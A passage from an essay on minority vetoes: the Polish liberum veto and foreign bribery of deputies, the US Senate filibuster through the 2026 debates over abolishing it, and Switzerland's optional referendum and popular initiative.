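Foreign governments also bought vetoes. Kosińska, in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, dates Russia's first known attempt to break up a Sejm to 1718, when Augustus II was trying to free himself from Peter the Great's influence. The attempt failed, but Russia then built a network of paid supporters. In years when the Sejm met, Russia set aside about 20,000 rubles (some 10,000 ducats) for bribes, along with furs and jewels as gifts. In treaties signed between 1720 and 1764, Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the Commonwealth's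 constitution unchanged. Prussia supplied money and helped hide Russia's part. France joined in from 1729, hoping that a weak Commonwealth would be more likely to elect the French candidate as its next king.

In 1744 the court of Augustus III hoped that the Sejm, meeting at Grodno, would enlarge the army. A deputy named Wilczewski called on the Prussian minister to discuss some local business, as his assembly had told him to. According to the Polish court's statement, which The London Gazette printed that December, the two agreed that Wilczewski would receive 3,000 ducats and a post as lieutenant colonel in the Prussian army if he broke up the session.

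Wilczewski confessed instead. The Gaceta de Madrid reported that he told the deputies of the bribe, threw a purse of ducats on the speaker's table and named other deputies and some senators as accomplices. The deputies demanded that he prove his accusations or be punished, and many refused to do any other business until they had settled the matter. The quarrel took up the last three days of the session, so the Sejm passed nothing, which was the purpose of the deal. Wilczewski had to retract his accusations in public.

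The Polish court had an interest in blaming Prussia for the failure of the 1744 Sejm, and Perłakowski holds that Russia was the main force behind it. Prussian and Russian involvement are compatible, since Kosińska finds that Russia often used Prussian money as cover in these years.

The liberum veto made bribery cheap because, as with Rome's tribunes, more veto holders meant more chances of finding a willing one. If each of 150 deputies independently has a 2 percent chance of being willing to sell his veto, the chance that at least one is willing is about 95 percent. A foreign court might have to buy half the chamber to block a bill under majority rule, or 41 of 100 members under the United States Senate's modern rule for most bills. Under the liberum veto, it needed only one deputy and could pick whoever asked for the least.

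Reformers could not realistically outbid a foreign court. At Wilczewski's price, Russia's usual budget would have covered three deputies. Paying all 150 deputies that much to keep quiet would have cost 450,000 ducats, and any one of them could still have taken a second bribe. A deputy also kept the whole of any bribe but received only a small part of the benefit of a stronger army.

Yet foreign money did not always work. Russian and Prussian diplomats failed to break up the sessions of 1718, 1724 and 1726. In 1718 the king and nobles both wanted Russian troops out of the country, and in 1726 the two envoys did not cooperate well. A deputy had to object in front of his colleagues, so money alone probably couldn't persuade him when nearly all of them were against him.

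### Liberty and anarchy

Defenders of the veto also worried about bribery, but by the king. After 1652 many nobles came to believe that a lone objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to corrupt. In a chamber of 150, a king could pass any law under majority rule by buying 76 deputies, but under the liberum veto he would have to win over all 150. This argument is sound for new laws, but the veto also meant that anyone who wanted to obstruct the chamber had to bribe only one deputy, which was dangerous for a country that needed a larger army.

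The fear of the king had some basis. Lewandowska-Malec points out that kings of the Vasa dynasty repeatedly tried to have their successors chosen while they were still alive, which would have deprived nobles of a free election. In 1660, while John Casimir's court was preparing major constitutional reforms, Fredro published a defense of the right to object. He argued that it let a minority protect the constitution from a reckless majority.

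The veto also protected provinces. Each deputy answered to the assembly that had sent him, and nobles regarded one another as equals whatever their wealth or region. On this view, a majority that imposed a tax on an unwilling province violated that equality. Roháč (2008), in *It Is by Unrule That Poland Stands*, credits the Commonwealth's institutions as a whole with restraining the king, protecting nobles' property and accommodating religious differences. Calhoun later cited Poland in his *Disquisition on Government* to argue that government by unanimous consent was workable (see Bet On It's *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule*). In Poland, as in Calhoun's South, the people with this protection ruled over others who had none. Most of the Commonwealth's inhabitants were peasants with no vote in the Sejm.

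Montesquieu took the opposing view in *The Spirit of the Laws*, writing that Poland's laws aimed at the independence of each individual and resulted in the oppression of all. The priest and educator Stanisław Konarski made the case in a four-volume work that he began publishing in 1761. In a passage quoted by Zintegrowana Platforma Edukacyjna, a Polish educational website, he defined anarchy as a state without counsel or government and warned that it would destroy liberty. Few people had said so publicly before him. Tazbir (2006) notes that the historian Władysław Konopczyński could find just over a dozen people who urged reform of the Sejm before 1791.

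### Majority rule through confederation

Nobles could lawfully get around the veto by forming a confederation, an armed league for a particular purpose that decided by majority vote. When the Sejm met as a confederation, no single deputy could stop it. But a confederation needed broad support or an army. When reformers in the 1740s planned to use a confederated Sejm to abolish the veto, the neighboring powers threatened war.

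After Augustus III died in 1763, a confederated Sejm met in 1764 with Russian troops in the country, and the Czartoryskis, whom Russia supported, used it to limit the veto. Kosińska explains that they succeeded because the experienced Russian ambassador was ill and his new colleague did not see what they were doing. Andrzej Zamoyski argued for majority voting in a speech to this Sejm. He said that Poles had started to tolerate broken sessions only when they began electing kings from foreign families, whom they did not trust. Zielińska notes that the Sejm had in fact never had majority rule, but she accepts that distrust of foreign kings played a part.

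Catherine II of Russia was furious about the attack on the veto and about the Sejm's refusal to give religious minorities equal political rights. Russian soldiers seized several senators in Warsaw and took them to Russia. Under this pressure, the Commonwealth accepted a treaty in 1768 that restored the veto for the most important matters. The treaty also made Russia the guarantor of the constitution, so the nobles could no longer lawfully give up their veto without Russia's consent.

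In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take large parts of the Commonwealth's territory, and they wanted the Sejm to approve. The deputy Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop the session of 1773 from becoming a confederation, which could approve the loss by majority vote. Kosińska thinks this may have been the only attempt to use the veto as its defenders had imagined, by one honest man among bribed or frightened colleagues. Russia threatened to abolish the whole state unless the Sejm ignored him, and the Sejm ratified the partition.

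Another confederated Sejm, which met from 1788, ended the veto by establishing majority rule in its Constitution of 3 May 1791. The following year, Russian troops invaded in support of a confederation of Polish opponents of the constitution. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, under Russian and Prussian pressure, approved a second partition. A third partition ended the Commonwealth in 1795.

### How far the veto caused the partitions

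In his 1918 history of the veto, Konopczyński called it a constitutional anomaly, and Lewandowska-Malec says Polish schools have taught this judgment ever since. In the more recent *Liberty's Double-Edged Sword*, McKenna blames political leaders who cynically abused the liberties they should have defended.

Lewandowska-Malec gives more weight to the wars of the seventeenth century, which she says kings began to pursue their families' claims. Invasion and plague killed a large part of the population and ruined the economy on which taxes depended. The veto did not cause these losses, most of which came before deputies used it regularly. *Liberum veto*, on the Lithuanian history website ldkistorija.lt, expresses doubt that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state. It adds that local assemblies made the most necessary decisions when a Sejm failed.

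But local assemblies could not replace a national army or foreign service. Kosińska argues that the paralysis of the Sejm left the Commonwealth without adequate taxes, soldiers or allies, so that foreign armies crossed it freely during the Seven Years' War of 1756–1763. The veto therefore contributed to the Commonwealth's weak finances. The Sejm of 1717 had created a small permanent military budget, and sessions that could have enlarged it failed in 1738, 1740, 1744, 1746 and 1748.

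The neighbors' strength is harder to separate from the veto, because they used the veto to keep the Commonwealth weak but could also use force when the veto failed. Russia's invasion in 1792 suggests that by then it would not have accepted a Commonwealth that governed itself by majority. Abolishing the veto would have had a better chance in the late seventeenth century, before victory over Sweden at Poltava in 1709 made Russia the region's dominant power.

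## The United States Senate filibuster

In the United States Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block most bills with the filibuster, the use of delay to keep a bill from coming to a vote. This minority veto is much weaker than the Polish liberum veto, because it takes 41 people instead of one and because a simple majority of senators can abolish it. Both parties have abolished parts of it since 2013, but in early December 2026 it still applied to most bills.

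### How 41 senators stop a bill

The Senate has no motion that lets a simple majority end debate and pass a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that senators who have the floor can usually speak as long as they like, and that the Senate cannot vote while anyone still wants to speak. The main way to end debate is cloture. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate usually votes on it two working days later. If three-fifths of all senators (normally 60) agree, debate can continue for at most 30 more hours. Opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first when its supporters move to take it up and again on the bill itself.

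The rule requires 60 votes no matter how many senators are present, so opponents do not have to turn up. If 59 senators vote to end debate and nobody votes against, the debate continues.

They rarely have to speak, either. In the early 1970s, Senate leaders began putting obstructed bills on a separate track so that other work could continue. Before then, a filibuster held up everything else, and a determined majority could keep the Senate in session until the other side was exhausted. The political scientist Gregory Wawro doubts that the tracks caused the later rise in filibusters. *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975* (Wawro 2010) argues that the Senate had become too busy for its leaders to wait out a long speech. Leaders now look for 60 votes in advance or drop the bill.

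The 41 cannot pass anything themselves, but they can bargain. A bill's supporters often accept changes they dislike to avoid a filibuster.

### From 1806 to the 60-vote threshold

The historical evidence that the founders designed the filibuster is poor, though senators of both parties have said they did. The National Constitution Center's *Is Aaron Burr really the father of the filibuster* quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning in *Federalist* 22 that government would be weak if a stubborn minority could control the majority.

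The early Senate had a previous question motion, which the House later used to cut off debate. In 1805 Vice President Aaron Burr told senators that their rulebook was a mess and singled out this motion as unnecessary. They dropped it in 1806. Political scientist Sarah Binder argues in *The history of the filibuster*, testimony published by Brookings, that they did so by mistake and weren't trying to protect minorities. Brookings' *Senate filibuster was created by mistake* dates the first real filibuster to 1837, although a senator had complained in 1789 that colleagues were trying "to talk away the time."

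Another scholar objected that the House kept the motion and still had more obstruction than the Senate in the following decades. Binder replied, in Washington Monthly's *Back to 1806 the accidental origins of the Senate filibuster* (2012), that the House could later turn its rule into a limit on debate, but the Senate no longer had one to convert. Senators could endlessly debate any proposal to create such a rule. The U.S. Senate's *About Filibusters and Cloture* reports that when Henry Clay threatened in 1841 to limit debate on a national bank bill, William King of Alabama told him to book his boarding house for the whole winter.

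The Senate first limited the filibuster in March 1917, a few weeks before the United States entered the First World War. Eleven senators had blocked a bill to arm merchant ships, and after a public outcry the Senate adopted a rule that let two-thirds of those voting end a debate (National Constitution Center, *Filibustering in the modern Senate*). Wawro counts only 23 votes to end debate, known as cloture votes, between 1919 and 1960, of which four succeeded. He and his coauthor Eric Schickler think the rule still mattered, because a leader with two-thirds of the Senate behind him could persuade opponents to give up without a vote.

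By the 1950s reformers were trying to lower the threshold for ending debate at the start of almost every new Congress. In 1969 Vice President Hubert Humphrey, who was presiding, ruled that a simple majority could end debate on a rule change at the start of a Congress. The Senate voted 51 to 47 to end debate, then 53 to 45 to overturn his ruling. In February 1975 the Senate voted 51 to 42 for a motion that opened the way to ending debate by majority vote. Within a week it reversed that vote as part of a compromise that set the threshold at three-fifths of the whole Senate, except for changes to the rules, which would still require two-thirds of those voting.

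The compromise lowered the number of votes needed to end a debate when all 100 senators vote, but it moved the burden of attendance from opponents to supporters. Suppose 60 senators want to end a debate and 40 do not. Under the old rule, the 60 lost if all 40 opponents voted but won if ten of them stayed away, because 60 is two-thirds of 90. Under the new rule, the 60 win however many opponents vote, but they lose if even one of their own is absent.

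### The nuclear option

The rule is hard to change formally, because opponents can filibuster the change and ending that filibuster takes a two-thirds vote. But a simple majority can decide what the rule means, through a procedure senators call the nuclear option. A member of the majority claims that a simple majority is enough for some step. The presiding officer rejects the claim, since the rule plainly requires 60 votes, and the member appeals to the full Senate. If a majority votes to overturn the ruling, the majority's reading becomes a precedent that binds later decisions. PBS's *How Republicans are trying to change Senate rules to push through Trump* compares the first steps to setting up bowling pins to knock them down.

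A Senate majority blocked by a filibuster can abolish the filibuster at any time. Since 2013, both parties have done this for votes to confirm presidential nominees.

| Date | Majority | What changed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 21, 2013 | Democrats | A simple majority can end debate on any nominee except to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| April 6, 2017 | Republicans | The same for Supreme Court nominees | 52–48 |
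| April 3, 2019 | Republicans | Debate after cloture falls from 30 hours to 2 for most lower posts | 51–48 |
| September 11, 2025 | Republicans | The Senate can confirm most executive nominees in groups | 53–45 |

Republicans already had the votes to confirm each nominee in 2025, so that year's rule change addressed delay. Democrats were forcing the Senate to consider nominees one at a time, and Axios' *Senate GOP invokes "nuclear option" to confirm batches of Trump nominees* (2025) reported a backlog of more than 140. The average confirmation time had risen from 49 days to 193 over six administrations, according to OPB's *Senate Republicans turn to ‘nuclear option’ to speed confirmation of Trump nominees* (2025). A week after the change, the Senate confirmed 48 people in a single vote. By October 7, it had confirmed 298 civilian nominees, more than a third of them in the latest batch, according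 to the Senate Republican Leader (2025). Judges and cabinet members still need individual votes.

For taxes and spending, a majority can use budget reconciliation, a procedure Congress created in 1974. Debate on these bills is limited by law, so opponents cannot filibuster them. In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to pass President Trump's main tax and spending bill in the Senate by 51 votes to 50. But a senator can challenge any provision that has only an incidental effect on the budget, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes. Reconciliation therefore suits a tax cut much better than a voting law. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 similarly limits debate on resolutions that overturn recent regulations.

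### Pressure to abolish it, 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, the federal government shut down because Democrats would not advance a funding bill without an extension of health insurance subsidies. At a breakfast on November 5, Trump told Republican senators to end the filibuster and reopen the government without Democratic votes. Republicans had 53 seats, but their leader, John Thune, said afterward that he knew how senators would vote and that "it's not happening" (Newsday, 2025). The shutdown ended the following week, when eight members of the Democratic caucus voted for a funding bill that did not extend the subsidies.

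Trump tried again in 2026 over the SAVE America Act, which would require voters to show identification and proof of citizenship. The House had passed it, but Democrats would not provide the votes it needed in the Senate. In March, Trump demanded that Thune name the Republicans blocking the way and promised that voters would never elect them again. Thune answered that he did not have 51 votes even for a milder change that would require opponents to stand and talk, according to Michigan Public's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026). In July, when the White House said Trump's patience was running out, Thune suggested that his press secretary or someone else "get on the phone and get the votes" (Alic and Lim, 2026, *Thune retorts after White House says Trump patience is dwindling on SAVE*).

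The November 2026 elections gave Democrats the decision on whether to keep the filibuster. They will have 56 seats from January 3, 2027, counting two independents. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to end the filibuster, ran against Chuck Schumer for party leader and lost by 38 votes to 12 on December 1. *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026) reported that Schumer, when asked about the filibuster, said Democrats would soon discuss it at length. Thune pleaded with Democrats the same day to keep it, according to *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (Becker, 2026), an article on a conservative website.

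Democrats need 51 of their own votes to abolish the filibuster, since Vice President Vance would break a tie against them. They can lose five senators, but four (John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King) have publicly opposed abolition, so two more would be enough to stop it. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) finds more support for narrower changes, such as exempting certain kinds of law.

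Abolishing the filibuster would not let Democrats pass much before 2029, because Trump can veto their bills and they are 11 seats short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Binder told Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, that she doubts they will do it, since they would gain nothing immediately and could help a later Republican majority. Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, thinks a Republican president makes this the right moment. One argument for his view is that neither party could exploit the change for two years, and neither knows who will benefit after that. Another is that Democrats might have fewer than 51 votes for abolition in 2029, though they can wait if they expect to keep their majority.

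### Why a majority keeps a rule that blocks it

A majority that keeps the filibuster gives up laws it could pass today. In return, it may be able to block the other party's laws later. Let G be what the majority would gain now by abolishing the veto, p the chance that it becomes the minority, and L what it would then lose by having no veto. Senators usually care less about later losses than about present gains, so multiply the later loss by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. The majority keeps the veto if

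δ × p × L > G

Suppose G is 20, L is 60, p is one half and δ is 0.8. The future protection the veto gives the majority is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 60 = 24. This is more than G, so the majority keeps the rule, but small changes in these values could reverse the result.

| Case | Value of future protection | Gain from abolishing now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 24 | 20 | Keep |
| Chance of losing power falls to 40% | 19.2 | 20 | Abolish |
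| 25% chance that the other party would abolish the veto anyway | 18 | 20 | Abolish |
| A hostile president would veto most of the new laws | 24 | 2 | Keep |

In the third case, the majority cannot count on still having the veto when it is next in the minority. Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin made this argument in November 2025, when he said Republicans should not be "schmucks" who let Democrats end the filibuster first. If each party expects the other to end it, the veto can disappear even though both would prefer to keep it. The fourth case is close to the Democrats' position in 2027.

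In the model, there is also a limit to how much a minority can block before the majority does better by abolishing the veto. With the starting numbers, the minority can block laws worth up to 24 to the majority. This fits the history of nominations, where the majority changed the rules after long campaigns of obstruction, although each minority thought its obstruction was justified.

With these values of p and δ, the veto survives only if L is at least two and a half times G. Senators might fear the other party's laws that much more than they want their own. Reconciliation also helps keep G low, because it lets a majority pass many of its tax and spending plans without changing the filibuster. It may therefore have protected the veto on everything else.

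Politicians' changes of mind only partly fit the model. Schumer in 2005 and Mitch McConnell in 2010, both then in the minority, praised the Senate for restraining majorities, and both later helped weaken the filibuster. But in April 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter defending the filibuster for bills. Mike Lee of Utah signed it and now leads the campaign to abolish the filibuster, again with his party in control. Fetterman campaigned against the filibuster in 2022 but called that position "horribly wrong" in 2026, after seeing Republicans win the presidency and both houses in 2024.

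The weeks after the 2026 election are a better test. Until January, Republicans could end the filibuster, pass the SAVE America Act and rely on Trump's veto to stop Democratic laws for two more years. They would benefit immediately and face any loss later. Thune promised extra working days and votes in this period (Political Wire's *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push* (2026)), but Republicans had not abolished the filibuster by early December. They may care a great deal about what Democrats could do after 2029, and they may also have reasons that the model leaves out.

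Senators decide as individuals, and loose rules on debate give each of them power. Wawro finds that in the decades after 1917, some senators would not vote for cloture even on bills they supported, partly to protect their own influence. Thune has refused to end another custom, the "blue slip," which lets senators sign off on nominees to lower courts in their home states. He said it had helped him deal with the Biden administration over a vacancy in South Dakota. Senators with this kind of leverage may want to keep it whichever party is in charge.

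Senators may also like having the filibuster to blame. If a bill needs 60 votes and cannot get them, nobody finds out whether it had 51, and members who privately dislike the bill avoid a fight with their own voters. Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, said in the summer of 2026 that another 25 or 30 colleagues opposed abolishing the filibuster but would not say so, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). If he was right, around half of the Republicans were leaving four or five colleagues to face Trump's anger. We cannot tell from his remark how many of them also disliked the bill. Democrats are divided too, and Wawro warned in Greene's *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (2026) that the 56 will not all vote the same way.

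### Moderation and gridlock

The filibuster can moderate a new law or block it, depending on the law already in force. Suppose the minimum wage is $7 an hour, the majority wants $15, and the senator who would cast the sixtieth vote wants $10. As with Oregon's school budgets, that senator will accept anything up to $13, because $13 is as far from $10 as $7 is. The majority therefore gets $13 instead of $15. But if the minimum wage is already $12, the sixtieth senator would refuse any increase and the majority would never propose a cut, so nothing passes. The same is true of any minimum wage between $10 and $15.

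The range in which laws get stuck grows as the parties move apart. Binder notes that few senators are now near the political center. She said that if Democrats rewrote a bill to win four Republicans, it might move so far that it attracted a dozen or more, and many Democrats might no longer want it. Wawro concludes that the modern Senate can rarely act without a supermajority. He does not think this was true between 1917 and 1975, when the Senate passed many important laws by narrow margins.

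Refusing a funding bill is different, because it can close part of the government. In early 2026, after federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota, Democrats refused to fund immigration enforcement without new limits on agents' conduct. The Department of Homeland Security shut down on February 14, and airport screeners went weeks without pay. In late March the Senate unanimously agreed to fund everything in the department except the agencies in dispute. With 47 seats, Democrats could not have won that concession under majority rule. But the House passed a different bill, the department was still shut in early April, and Republicans were trying to fund the agencies through reconciliation.

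### Whom the veto has protected

For much of the twentieth century, southern senators defending racial segregation were the most consistent users of the filibuster. In 1922 they stopped the Dyer anti-lynching bill. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina spoke for 24 hours and 18 minutes against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which passed in a weakened form. The Senate first overcame a filibuster of a major civil rights bill in 1964, when it voted 71 to 29 to end debate. Mathis (2026), in *Are Democrats ready to kill the filibuster?*, quotes the incoming Texas senator James Talarico calling the filibuster a "Jim Crow relic," a reference to the system of segregation laws.

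The filibuster is older than those laws, but it helped preserve them. Wawro cites Binder and Steven Smith, who found 16 cases between 1917 and 1975 in which filibusters killed a bill that seemed to have the support of both houses and the president. They argue that serious civil rights laws would have come earlier without the filibuster. Wawro adds that nobody can be sure the bills before the 1960s had firm majorities. The minority of senators who blocked them represented governments at home that kept most Black citizens from voting.

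The filibuster protects whichever senators are in the minority, whether they represent few people or many. Gréta Bedekovics of the Center for American Progress, a progressive research group, calculated in a 2024 report that senators from the 21 least populous states could block almost any bill while representing 11 percent of the population. This is an extreme case, because those states include Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and the Dakotas and do not vote as a bloc. A minority of senators from large states could also block a bill while representing more than half of the country.

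Public opinion has moved in the filibuster's favor. In Gallup polls between 1947 and 1964, more people wanted to let a simple majority end debate than wanted to keep the two-thirds rule. In similar polls in the 2000s, most respondents wanted to keep a supermajority requirement. Wawro advises caution about these answers because many people know little about Senate procedure.

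## The Swiss optional referendum

In Switzerland, any 50,000 voters can force a national vote on a new federal law by signing a petition within 100 days of the law's publication. If most of those who vote say no, the law fails. This popular veto, called the optional referendum, dates from the constitution of 1874.

The first two votes took place on 23 May 1875. Voters accepted a law on civil marriage by 213,199 to 205,069 and rejected a law on the right to vote by 207,263 to 202,583. By the end of 1877 they had rejected five of the first seven laws that opponents challenged, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Die ersten 7 fakultativen Referenden auf Bundesebene*. The other law they accepted was on factory work. Parliament twice proposed a tax on men who did not serve in the army, and voters rejected it both times.

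### From signatures to a vote

*Faktenblatt Referendum* (Parlamentsdienste, 2024), a guide by the parliament's staff, explains that eight of the 26 cantons can also demand a vote. A simple majority of the votes cast decides, and unlike in Italy, there is no minimum turnout. Until 1977, citizens needed 30,000 signatures to demand a vote, equal to about 7 percent of the votes cast on the marriage law in 1875. They now need 50,000, or about 2 percent of the votes cast in a typical referendum. The share has fallen partly because women have been able to vote since 1971.

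The government cannot choose which laws face a vote. *Comparative Perspectives* contrasts this with plebiscites, which governments call when they want public support for a policy. But Swiss voters can only accept or refuse the whole law. A refusal usually leaves the old law in force, so it seldom causes an emergency like a failed school budget in Oregon. Voters also cannot challenge the federal budget, so they cannot shut down the government.

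Most laws never face a vote. The parliament's staff counted laws and other measures that voters could have challenged over four parliamentary terms.

| Term | Open to challenge | Put to a vote | Struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 241 | 7 | 3 |
| 2011–2015 | 247 | 12 | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 204 | 12 | 5 |
| 2019–2023 | 244 | 21 | 8 |
| Total | 936 | 52 | 18 |

Voters therefore struck down about 2 percent of these measures, but about a third of those they voted on. Opponents did better in the early decades, winning 26 of the 40 votes held up to 1931. Over the whole period to March 2024, voters accepted 58 percent of the 209 laws that opponents brought to a vote, according to the Federal Statistical Office's leaflet *Politics* (2024).

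Recent results have often been close. On 24 November 2024 voters rejected a motorway expansion and two changes to tenancy law. The same day they accepted a reform of health care financing, with 53.3 percent in favor according to Swissvotes, a database at the University of Bern. In September 2025 a law creating a state-run electronic identity card passed with 50.4 percent in favor.

### How the threat of a vote shapes laws

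As in Oregon, the number of refusals is a poor measure of how much the veto matters. In 1970 the political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued that Swiss lawmakers had learned to change their bills to avoid a vote. Any organization that could plausibly collect the signatures and win the vote could threaten a referendum, so the government began to involve such organizations before it finished a draft.

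Sciarini (2022), in *Le processus législatif*, describes the two main ways officials involve outside groups in drafting a law. They can appoint a committee that includes people from interest groups, or send a draft to parties, cantons and associations for written comments. The Swiss call the second method consultation. Neidhart thought that the threat of a referendum had also led the large parties to govern together.

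The history of the government fits his argument quite well. The Radicals, a liberal party, governed alone for decades after 1848. After 1874, the Catholic-Conservatives, who had little hope of a majority in parliament, used referendums to bring down one important Radical project after another (Linder and Mueller 2021, *Consensus Democracy*). In 1891 the Radicals gave them one of the seven seats in the Federal Council, the Swiss government. The Social Democrats got their first seat in 1943, and since 1959 the main parties have nearly always shared the seats.

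Other pressures also encouraged power-sharing. Proportional elections ended the Radicals' majority in parliament in 1919, and the Social Democrats joined the government during the Second World War, when the Swiss wanted unity. Belgium and the Netherlands developed habits of sharing power without a Swiss-style referendum.

There is some evidence that the threat of a referendum changes individual laws. In the debate over an energy law, the left and center parties agreed to more money for insulating buildings, partly to satisfy business. Swissinfo reports that the right-wing Swiss People's Party forced a vote anyway, but that most Radicals backed the law, which helped it win comfortably in 2017. Sciarini and Trechsel found that between 1947 and 1995, the more members of the National Council (the larger chamber) supported a law, the less likely it was to face a referendum. Among laws that did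 face one, support in parliament made no difference to their chances of passing. A broad compromise seems to help mainly by keeping opponents from starting a campaign.

The evidence for consultation is weaker. In *Les effets de la consultation sur les processus de décision* (2011), Sciarini compared measures from the 1995–1999 parliament and found that consultation made no difference to whether a law faced a referendum. It sometimes increased conflict in parliament, perhaps because it committed groups to a public position. Early talks with a few key groups did reduce conflict in some cases, but these talks are hidden from everyone else.

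Sciarini's data covered only about 200 measures, few of which faced a referendum, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. Comparing laws with and without consultation also cannot fully test Neidhart's argument, because lawmakers may fear a referendum in both cases. Sägesser studied 14 new or completely rewritten laws and concluded that consultation had considerable influence on them. Sciarini replied that in six of the 14 the changes were minor.

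Officials also consult to find technical mistakes and because they need the cantons to carry out federal laws. Between 2006 and 2014, 53 percent of consultations concerned government ordinances, which voters cannot challenge. The comment period normally lasts three months, but Sciarini found that bills with a consultation took more than two years longer than those without one, mostly because officials had to prepare the consultation and then deal with the replies.

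Sharing power no longer keeps the governing parties from opposing the government's laws. In the 1970s the Social Democrats, the People's Party or both opposed the government in 53 percent of optional referendums. Between 2011 and 2019 the figure was 90 percent. Such opposition weakens the bargain the Radicals made in 1891.

Even a successful veto may only delay a law. In 1977 the Federal Council proposed daylight saving time, which many neighboring countries were adopting. Farmers said that their cows would give less milk, forced a vote and won. Switzerland then had a different time from the countries around it. When parliament passed a new law two years later, blocking it would still have kept the old time, but that had become much less convenient, and the farmers gave in.

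### What voters know

*Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (Le News, 2025) reports that the Swiss have voted on close to ten national questions a year since 1991, including initiatives and constitutional changes. The signature requirement keeps this number manageable. Between 2007 and 2023 voters decided on about three challenged laws a year, while parties and interest groups checked the other 55 or so for any worth challenging.

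Before each vote, the government sends every voter a booklet with the text of the law, a short explanation, and the arguments of the government and the law's opponents. Parties and associations also publish recommendations, so someone who cannot judge a reform of health care financing can find out what a party or a doctors' association thinks of it.

This shortcut works if the voter has chosen an adviser who shares her goals, but it also gives the adviser influence. Across 555 federal votes since 1848, voters were more likely to follow parliament's recommendation when more questions were on the ballot the same day. We can't easily tell how much recommendations persuade people in general. *Decision shapers* points out that voters who already support a policy also tend to elect politicians who support it, so voters and politicians can agree without either influencing the other.

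Complicated laws might make voters more cautious, or they might win more support by offering something to many groups. Hessami (2016), in *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy*, notes that theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger.

Researchers have surveyed Swiss voters after federal votes since 1977. Erich Gruner and Hans Peter Hertig, who analyzed the early surveys, concluded that many voters knew too little to judge what was on the ballot. Hanspeter Kriesi, who studied votes from 1981 to 1999, was more optimistic. He found that the least informed people tended to stay home and that most of those who voted could give reasons for their choice. But a voter can give a campaign slogan as a reason without understanding the law. A review called *Recent insights on direct democracy* finds that newer studies cast more doubt than older ones on whether direct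 democracy makes citizens better informed.

The surveys also help lawmakers, because a no vote does not show what voters disliked. In March 2021 voters rejected an electronic identity card that private companies would have issued. Surveys found that many opponents objected to the companies' role, so lawmakers had good reason to put the state in charge in the version that passed in 2025.

Voters depend on the government for many facts, and it has sometimes given them wrong ones. In 2016 they narrowly rejected an initiative against tax rules that penalized some married couples. The government had told them that the rules affected about 80,000 two-income couples, but the real number was about 454,000. The Swiss Times' *There has never been a repeat of a referendum before* (2024) reports that the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result in 2019. The party behind the initiative launched a new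 one instead of having the vote repeated.

A similar problem arose with a law challenged by referendum. In 2022 voters narrowly agreed to raise women's retirement age to 65, and two years later the government admitted that it had greatly overestimated future pension spending. The court refused to annul the vote.

### From veto to initiative, 1874 to 1891

Between 1874 and 1891, Swiss voters could strike down a federal law but could not propose one. They could ask for a completely new constitution, but not for a change to a single article.

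A dispute over banknotes showed how awkward this was. In 1876 voters rejected a banknote law, with 38 percent in favor, according to Swissvotes. Some citizens wanted the federal government to have the sole right to issue banknotes, and by 1880 they had collected more than 50,000 signatures for a constitutional amendment. Parliament treated the petition as a request to rewrite the whole constitution and put that question to a vote. About two-thirds voted no, but the result could not show how many of them wanted to change only the banknote article.

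The Catholic-Conservatives wanted more than a veto because they could block new Radical laws but could not change the constitution the Radicals had won in 1874 or the election rules that favored the Radicals. In 1884 Josef Zemp, who later became the first Catholic-Conservative in the government, joined two colleagues in asking parliament to revise the constitution and extend popular rights. Many democrats and supporters of the labor movement also wanted citizens to be able to make proposals.

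In July 1891 voters approved the popular initiative for partial changes to the constitution. It gave them directive power, because a committee could now write the exact text of an amendment and collect signatures for it. Today an initiative needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months to reach a vote, and a majority of both voters and cantons to pass.

The most important early result of the popular initiative was probably proportional representation. The Radicals benefited from the old election rules and were unlikely to propose new ones, and the optional referendum could only stop what parliament had passed. So the Catholic-Conservatives and Social Democrats used the initiative. After two failures, they won in 1918, and the Radicals lost their majority at the next election.

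The initiative also let a majority act against a minority. The first initiative to succeed, in 1893, banned slaughtering animals without stunning them first, which outlawed Jewish ritual slaughter.

Since then, the veto has succeeded far more often at the ballot than the initiative. By March 2024 voters had accepted about 11 percent of 231 initiatives and struck down 42 percent of challenged laws. Opponents of a law need only one majority, and voters unsure about a change can vote to keep the status quo.

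But an initiative can put pressure on parliament without passing. When a committee proposed four weeks of paternity leave, parliament responded with a law that offered two. Politicians from the People's Party and young Radicals challenged the law, but voters upheld it in 2020. A campaign that could only block laws would have had no leverage, because there was no paternity leave law to block.

Even with the initiative, citizens do not set most of the agenda. According to figures Sciarini cites, popular initiatives started about 10 percent of the legislative processes that could lead to a federal vote between 1987 and 2015. The government and its administration started about half.

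### Urgent laws

In the 1930s, parliament increasingly avoided the optional referendum by declaring laws urgent. The economic crisis gave it a reason to act quickly, and groups of all kinds had been blocking laws. During the Second World War the Federal Council went further and issued about 1,800 emergency ordinances, none of which voters could challenge.

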